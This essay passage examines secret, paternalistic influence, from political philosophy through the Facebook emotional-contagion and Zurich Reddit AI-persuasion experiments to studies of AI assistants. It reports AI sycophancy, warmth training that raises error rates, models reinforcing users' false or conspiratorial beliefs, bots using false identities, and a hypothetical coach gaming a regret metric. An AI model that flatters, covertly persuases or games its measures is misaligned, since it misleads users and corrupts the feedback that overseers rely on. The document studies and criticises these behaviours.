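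Caplan suspects that this comes close to a circular defence of democracy. If "reasonable" people are just those who accept liberal principles, it is no surprise that all reasonable people accept them. Estlund has a good answer to part of this worry. He says everyone needs some exclusions, because otherwise Nazis would have a veto. But he does not settle which views are disqualified, and the theory's conclusions depend heavily on which ones are.

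Another objection is that reasonable people also disagree about justice, so a principle that forbids appeals to the good life should forbid appeals to justice as well. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice can still argue from shared premises about freedom, equality and fairness, whereas the nun and the trader may have no shared premises. This sounds right for a dispute about tax rates but is less convincing for abortion, where the two sides share few premises about the question that divides them.

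These principles are about the state, which people can't easily avoid. A company that openly sells a Carmelite life-planning app, with constant reminders to pray, wrongs nobody, because the trader needn't buy it. The principles become relevant to companies when customers can't leave or, like Ana, don't know what they have bought.

### Secret moralities

People can't endorse a policy they have never heard of. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls required principles of justice to be ones that everyone could publicly acknowledge. Sidgwick's utilitarianism fails this test because it sometimes permits an act only if it is done in secret. Sidgwick recognised that this doctrine would be dangerous if widely believed, and concluded that utilitarians should keep the doctrine itself fairly secret.

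Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. An elite runs people's lives by a theory it keeps secret from them, while they follow simpler rules. The description fits Ana's company well, because the company plans her life by a theory of her good while she attributes the results to luck.

The obvious complaint is that secrecy prevents correction. Ana can't tell the company that loyalty matters to her if she doesn't know it is influencing her friendships. A utilitarian can agree, because uncorrected mistakes have bad results. Williams's objection goes further, since a governor who never made a mistake would still treat his subjects as people to manage rather than reason with. A convinced utilitarian will not count this as a separate wrong, and there is no further argument to settle the disagreement.

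In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin answered the insult by arguing that utilitarianism suits officials better than private people. Officials make decisions for large numbers of strangers, know mostly averages, and have to act through general rules. People need to know those rules to plan around them, which rules out most of the secrecy. The argument works well for a ministry of health but poorly for Ana's system. Goodin's official calculates impersonally because he can't know each citizen, whereas the system has more information about Ana than her friends do and treats her differently from everyone else.

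Arneson holds the more radical view that nobody, not even a majority, has a basic right to power over others. He thinks an arrangement of power is justified if it produces better results than any feasible alternative, counting respect for people's rights among the results. Ana's company could in principle have standing on this view. But Arneson is judging institutions, so he has to ask what would happen if companies in general could do what this one did.

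Suppose that nine in ten companies that secretly manage their users raise each user's wellbeing by 2 points, while the tenth exploits its users and lowers each user's wellbeing by 25. The average effect is a loss of 0.7 points. If the law required openness, the benefit might halve to 1 point, but users would catch the exploiter early and lose only 5. Openness would then have the better average result, a gain of 0.4. But if only one company in fifty were an exploiter, secrecy would have the better result, with an average gain of 1.46 points compared with 0.88 under openness.

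At that point, someone who judges institutions by results would have to accept secret benefactors. Pettit and Rawls wouldn't, and many readers will agree with them. But Arneson can ask what Ana gains from their principles if those principles would leave every user of every such system worse off.

### Policies that nobody agreed to

Governments also act on people without their agreement. They fluoridate water, set speed limits and tax people who voted against the tax. Estlund points out that most people have never consented to the state they live under. He rejects Locke's suggestion that they consent by enjoying its benefits, because people could then consent without realising it.

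Unanimous consent is unattainable in any large population. If each resident of a town independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to fluoridation, the chance of unanimity would be about 37 per cent in a town of a thousand people and about 0.005 per cent in a town of ten thousand. Requiring everyone's agreement would therefore make public policy impossible. The company behind Ana's system might argue that it is only doing what the health ministry does.

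A town has a single water supply, so everybody gets fluoride or nobody does, and somebody has to decide for the whole town. Ana's system, by contrast, works person by person. It can serve only the people who say yes, so the company can't claim that it has to decide for everyone.

Another difference is the procedure. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, where a properly reached verdict binds the jailer even if the jury got it wrong, because trials are public, tend to reach the truth, and don't rank some citizens above others. Similarly, a citizen can be obliged to pay a somewhat unjust tax. Being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of standing. The company has only its correct answer about Ana, with no procedure behind it that she or anyone else could recognise.

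Estlund uses an idea he calls normative consent to explain why people must obey such procedures. If it would be wrong for you to refuse someone's authority, your refusal has no effect, and you are under that authority as if you had agreed to it. Suppose I have helped you a great deal lately and now need your help to clean my garage. You would be wrong to refuse to work under my direction, so you have a duty to do as I ask. He thinks citizens would similarly be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent democracy, because everyone has a duty to help maintain a system of justice.

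The company can't use this argument, because Ana has no duty to let strangers improve her social life. Even where a refusal is wrong, Estlund limits what follows from it. Normative consent can create duties to obey, but it doesn't permit anyone to interfere with a person's body or property. If I wrongly refuse to lend you my car, you still may not take it, and rearranging Ana's messages is much more like taking the car than like giving her a duty to obey.

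This doesn't make states inherently better than companies. Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a health ministry that ran Ana's system in secret would have more power than the company and no better standing. A harder case is a parliament that openly passes a law allowing secret wellbeing systems. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that the public can debate and accept a deceptive practice in advance, as with unmarked police cars. The law would meet her test. But drivers who get a speeding ticket learn what happened and can appeal, while Ana couldn't appeal because she would never know which coincidences the system had arranged.

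Some companies can't avoid influencing people. A social network, for example, has to put posts in some order, and any order will affect its users' moods. This was the situation in the first of two experiments on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

### Facebook's emotional news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread between people who don't meet. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words in one experiment and some containing negative words in a parallel one. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each experiment had a control group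 whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. People wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the fall in positive words was about one word for every five people.

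The study claims that friends' emotions influence our moods, but it measured only the words people wrote. Someone whose feed is full of good news may write more cheerfully out of politeness. The evidence that Facebook made anybody happier or sadder is therefore weak, and if it did, the change was tiny.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. By the standard of real authorisation discussed earlier, they hadn't. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly to the lack of informed consent and of meaningful outside review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma,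 said that Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research because it was a private company. But he was concerned that its practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Facebook's best defence is that it had to rank posts somehow and was always testing new ways of doing it. This defence works for a test of which posts people find relevant, but much less well for a test of whether hiding friends' good news makes people gloomier. The group that saw fewer negative posts is closer to Ana's case, since Facebook was, if anything, cheering them up, but they had no more say than the other group. Pettit's complaint applies equally to both groups, because Facebook showed that it could adjust the emotional tone of hundreds of thousands of people's feeds without any of them noticing.

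Perversely, Facebook drew the outcry by publishing the results, and a company that ran the same test and kept quiet would have escaped criticism. Anyone who takes publicity seriously should want rules that cover the experiment itself, whether or not the company reports it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with almost four million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, that person awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly entered these debates with accounts run by language models. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

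- a generic reply, written from the post alone
- a personalised reply, written with the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments
- a reply in the community's style, from a model trained on comments that had won deltas

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, but people later deleted many of these, which left 478 for the analysis.

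| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The replies did far better than ordinary users' comments, but unlike most comments, they had been through a selection process. The profiling made no detectable difference. A delta is also a public courtesy in a debating game, and nobody checked whether people still held their new opinions a month later.

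Some of the accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

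The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments, but said that the topic was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes their view that the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". The university also defended the project at first, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though its ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

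Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the researchers later issued a fuller apology, and that the university disclaimed responsibility because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

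The ChangeMyView case is a better test of standing than the Facebook one because the forum's members had asked to have their minds changed. They had invited argument on known terms, which excluded undisclosed AI. The researchers decided for themselves that the knowledge justified the experiment, after advice they were free to ignore. They may have been right, but deciding it themselves is almost exactly the expert/boss inference.

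The difficulty of getting four million people's consent doesn't excuse the researchers either. They could have asked the forum's moderators, whose job was to apply its rules. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators gladly help researchers who approach them first. Their permission would have come from a procedure the members know about, though it wouldn't have amounted to each member's consent. The moderators would probably have refused. If so, the researchers avoided asking because they expected a refusal, much like a company that doesn't ask Ana because she might decline.

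Someone who judges by results could defend the study by arguing that it might help protect millions of people from hostile bots, but they would also have to count the damage to the forum. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The Zurich accounts argued openly but hid who was arguing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a later experiment that hid the purpose instead. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks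 of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36.

This weakens one practical argument for secrecy, which is that people resist influence they can see. But it is only weak evidence about Ana's case, because her system mostly changes whom she meets and which messages she sees, and doesn't argue for anything.

### What European law prohibits

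The European Union's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits marketing or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
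- As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Ana's system plausibly meets the first three conditions. It let her believe that she was drifting away from her friend by chance, and she made decisions on that basis. But she is better off by most measures, so the last condition is hard to satisfy. Her loss of control over her own life would count only if a court treated it as a significant harm in itself. The old friend might have a better claim, since the Act also covers harm to other people, but the fading of one friendship may not be a significant enough harm.

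The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission thinks the ban is unlikely to apply because the long-term benefits outweigh the discomfort of quitting. It thus treats a good result as a reason to permit the method, which is closer to Arneson's view than to Estlund's or Pettit's. Other laws, such as those on data protection and unfair commercial practices, may still restrict such systems.

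The Facebook experiment would probably have escaped the ban as well, since a change of one word in a thousand is hardly a significant harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports that language models shifted the position of people's posts on contested topics while polishing them, even when told to preserve the meaning, and that in simulations these small shifts added up across a network. According to the institute, the Act doesn't directly address this kind of influence.

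Legislators could close the gap by dropping the requirement of harm, but the ban would also cover an app that helps someone's friends plan a surprise party. A narrower rule would require a company to tell users whenever its system aims to change their habits or relationships, which Ana's company could have done in one sentence.

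## Approval, wellbeing and user choice in AI assistants

Even if Ana's company had told her what its system was for, it would still have had to decide what the system should aim at. The companies behind today's chatbots face the same question, even though their users know they are talking to a machine. These companies can aim for answers that people approve of straight away, answers that serve people better later, or the kind of help people would choose if they thought about it.

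Suppose Ana hangs up on her sister during a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether she was right. In a calmer mood, she once told it that she wants help with thinking things through, not verdicts. Here are three possible replies, with made-up scores out of 10:

| Reply | Ana's rating at the time | How she and her sister get on a month later | The kind of help she asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right to hang up." | 9 | 3 | No |
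| "You were unfair, and you should apologise." | 4 | 8 | No |
| "What do you think upset her?" | 6 | 7 | Yes |

A chatbot trained on Ana's immediate ratings would tell her she was right. One trained on how things stood a month later would tell her to apologise. One that followed her own request would ask the question, and she would get on slightly less well with her sister than if it had told her to apologise.

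### How training rewards approval

To train an assistant, companies often ask people which of two replies is better. A preference model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores, much as the ETHICS models learned to give the more pleasant of two scenarios a higher score. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well.

Rating replies one at a time works for a summary or a piece of code, because the user can judge the result at once. Anderson and colleagues explain why it works less well for personal advice. Suppose a woman asks week after week whether a man's vague messages mean he is interested. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true each time. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep her from facing the situation honestly, but someone rating a single reply has no reason to mark it down.

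Companies also train assistants on written principles, so users' approval isn't the only influence on them. The experiments by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, showed how badly a model can behave when simulated users' approval is the main influence.

### Siding with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. They used three sets of messages:

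- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 per cent higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47 per cent.

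The researchers report in their summary that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, but the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts results from how they selected those posts. The rates for general advice and harmful actions also exclude replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 1,400 replies to the harmful statements took a side. If each model answered all 6,560 statements, the typical model endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten, which is still worrying but much less than 47 per cent.

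Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which most people would have blamed them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who discussed one with the critical chatbot. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

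One of the experiments varied whether people thought a human or an AI system had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but the agreeable reply affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much when they thought an AI system had written it. People also often described the agreeable models as objective or fair.

This is good evidence that people can prefer a reply that makes them more one-sided, but weaker evidence that such replies lower their wellbeing. The researchers asked about intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know who apologised or whether it helped. They also didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

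No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts. A participant whose partner had treated her badly might have been right to feel she owed no apology, and criticism from a chatbot would not have helped her. An assistant that always tells people to apologise would judge quarrels no better than one that always tells them they were right.

### Training for warmth

Companies also train assistants to sound warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this also affects the content of the assistants' answers. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the resulting conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy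 theories and medicine.

The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. (The paper's abstract speaks of rises of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

The gap was bigger when the user seemed to need reassurance. When a message also expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When a user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by saying she thought the capital of France was London, the gap was 11 points.

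Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which got worse on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect to 7 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models made about as many errors as the original models or fewer. Instructing models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them.

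This is compatible with another result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that a friendly, human-like tone made no difference to how people judged their own part in a quarrel. They varied the tone while keeping the verdict the same, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model's tone can change its verdicts. Warmth needn't make a model less accurate, just as a doctor can be kind and still give the right diagnosis. But a company might train for warmth because its users like it, check the model on standard tests, and miss a loss of accuracy in its answers to people who are upset.

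Ibrahim and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. The study also measured the models' accuracy but not its effect on users' wellbeing. Wrong medical advice can cause a great deal of suffering later, so it is hard to believe that it is good for a person, even if a hedonist could say that comforting falsehoods sometimes are.

### What people rate highly in real conversations

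These experiments don't show how often assistants affect people's judgement in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the researchers used its language models to sort the conversations so that they didn't have to read them.

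In this study, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Ana counts as disempowered in the first way, because she is wrong about why her life improved. Her system would not show up in such a study, though, because it doesn't talk to her about what it is doing.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, graded as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly agreed that a user was the victim of an organised conspiracy. In another, it labelled someone's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In a third, it wrote series of romantic messages for people who sent them word for word, and told them how many hours to wait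 before replying.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

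Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people rating advice about love more generously than advice about code.

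When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, often because the user had come back to express regret. Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted false beliefs, the ratings were still above average. In the main sample, most users who had acted on such beliefs went on believing them.

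Asking people for their opinion later would only partly fix the problem. A follow-up survey would catch a message that someone regrets sending, but it would miss the harm to a man who ended a friendship over an imaginary conspiracy, still believes in it, and is grateful to the assistant for helping him see it.

The data have other limits. Only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. The models that sorted the conversations sometimes made mistakes. Relying on an assistant also isn't always bad, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who struggles with words may be glad of help with a letter of condolence and feel that it says exactly what she meant.

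High user ratings also don't automatically become rewards in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Selecting replies this way barely changed how often they were disempowering. This preference model was less biased towards such replies than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did little to select against them.

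### What the companies tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their assistants should behave. In Claude's constitution, from January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Relying on Claude for code may be fine for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, for example, but not for someone who does. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy.

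The constitution also counts influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, a test Ana's system would fail from the start.

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec reaches many of the same conclusions by a different route. Under it, the assistant should serve the goals of the people instructing it, within OpenAI's rules, and should not adopt goals of its own. It should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of an agenda. The edition also added a section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant.

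The main difference is that Anthropic makes the user's long-term wellbeing one of the things Claude should care about, whereas the Model Spec treats it more as a limit on how the assistant pursues the user's own goals. Suppose Ana asks an assistant for a fifteenth message to send to a man she is dating. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a direct reason to ask whether she would rather write this one herself. An assistant following the Model Spec would look for that reason in what Ana wants, or in signs that she is becoming dependent. Anthropic's approach therefore leaves more room for unrequested help, and so for meddling.

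Both companies revise these documents, which describe how the companies intend their assistants to behave and may not match what the assistants do. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they aren't evidence of how well it works.

### A mode that users switch on

Anderson and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary assistant for most tasks and adding an opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing. In this mode, the user chooses one of three roles for the assistant: a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, citing evidence or her stated goals. She can overrule it, change her goals or switch it to another role.

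The assistant would watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It might first slow down and point out the pattern, then ask whether the user wants it to take a different role, and only later suggest outside help.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to judge this mode by what happens after the conversation. Users who agree to it would answer questions days or weeks later about such things as regret and progress towards their goals. Researchers could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. If these measures prove reliable, developers could train on them in three ways, from cheapest to most expensive:

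- They could score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's point of view.
- They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward.
- They could compare whole conversations by their results, and favour those that people regretted less.

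Waiting a month is better than asking people at once, but it leaves the problem that defeated Hibbard's plan. Suppose 100 people leave their jobs on the coach's advice and 30 come to regret it. If the coach then persuades 20 of the 30 that they could not have known better, only 10 still report regret, although nobody's job has improved. A coach rewarded for low regret would have a reason to do this, just as one rewarded for life satisfaction would have a reason to teach people to expect less.

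Using these measures to check the coach is safer than using them to train it, and Anderson and colleagues also suggest starting with checks. Developers could compare the answers with facts that the coach can't talk people out of, such as whether they found another job. They could also ask users to write down their goals before the coach gives any advice, and measure progress against those goals.

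### Goals that users write themselves

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers also study how AI systems can help people flourish. The team, which includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. An assistant that merely avoids known faults may still do people little good. The team hopes an assistant that aims to help people flourish would also be less likely to flatter them.

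They recognise that such a programme can easily become paternalistic, particularly if a system contains hidden assumptions about the good life and nudges everyone towards them, so they argue that users and communities should decide what the system aims for. They contrast "consented guidance", where a person authorises a system to help her act on her deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. One person could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another could choose one that holds her to her ambitions.

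They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, rather than one company or regulator deciding what flourishing is. They consider institutions such as public constitutions for AI systems, audits, ways to settle disputes, and standards that let different systems work together.

This would partly answer Pettit's objection to the kindly master. If Ana could take her history to another provider and complain to an outside body, her good year would depend less on who owned one company. But having many providers helps only if she can tell good ones from bad, and each may find that flattery keeps customers.

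Giving the choice to both users and communities also creates a conflict that Laukkonen and colleagues' definition doesn't resolve. Suppose a strict religious community sets up its own assistant, and a nineteen-year-old member asks it whether she should leave. Under the community's goals, the assistant should try to keep her, but she may still be working out her own goals. Technocratic imposition could come from her community as easily as from a company in California. The assistant would respect her autonomy only if she could change its goals herself or use another assistant without the community's permission.

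### Whether opting in answers the objection

Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it. If Ana switches on the coach mode knowing what it will do, its bluntness isn't paternalistic, just as a running coach she hired isn't paternalistic when he tells her to do another lap. Opting in therefore answers the objection, provided that her consent is valid, which depends on how she came to choose the mode and what she understood about it.

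Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and they want auditors to check these. Suppose 15 out of 100 new users switch the coach on when it is off by default, and 75 keep it when it is on by default. The default alone would then determine whether 60 of them had the coach. If the company had set it to on, it couldn't claim that those 60 had chosen to be coached.

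Leaving it off by default is better because nobody gets a coach without asking for one. But those 60 people would have an assistant trained largely to please them, which they wouldn't have chosen either. The company could avoid a default by making every new user choose, with no option preselected. It would still have to name the options, and "Wellbeing mode" makes the alternative sound bad for you, whereas "This assistant will sometimes disagree with you about personal matters" describes what the user is agreeing to.

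The harder problem is that people can't foresee how a long relationship with an AI coach will change them. Ana can easily predict that the coach will contradict her, but she is less likely to predict that after a year she will consult it before every difficult conversation, or that it will have gradually talked her out of her loyalty to an old friend. By then, the coach will have helped shape the judgement she uses to decide whether to keep it.

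A user's right to overrule an AI coach doesn't fully protect her, because she can overrule only what she notices. She can say no if it tells her to leave her job, but she has no instruction to reject if it mentions three drawbacks of the job and only one attraction. Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely pushed back when they had asked Claude for moral verdicts. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that a machine had written the reply were no less influenced by it. Knowing the machine's objective might protect people better than knowing that it is a machine, but those experiments didn't test that.

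Some of the safeguards for standing consent would help here. Ana's permission could lapse after three months, and before renewing it she could see a summary of the larger decisions the coach had encouraged and spend a week without the coach. She still could not foresee everything, but, as with a drug trial, her consent can be valid if she knows roughly what kind of influence she is accepting and can stop.

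Opting in is also limited because the people who most need an assistant to disagree with them may be the least likely to ask for it. A man convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, for example, probably won't choose a coach. In the conversations where Claude reinforced false beliefs, users mostly sought confirmation and then built on it.

If the company switched the coach on for him anyway, it would be acting paternalistically. A soft paternalist could defend this if he were no longer competent to decide, and Sharma and colleagues think that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in an acute crisis. In less extreme cases, the company would do better to stop its ordinary assistant from telling people that their suspicions are confirmed when they aren't. This doesn't interfere with the man's choices or require his consent, because he can still believe he is being spied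 on and has no right to the assistant's agreement.

Finally, a user can consent only on her own behalf. When Ana asks who was right in the quarrel, her sister hasn't agreed to anything and isn't there to give her side. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add constraints to protect other people, and these should apply whichever role Ana chooses. A concierge that writes a cruel message at Ana's request respects her autonomy, but the message can hurt her sister.
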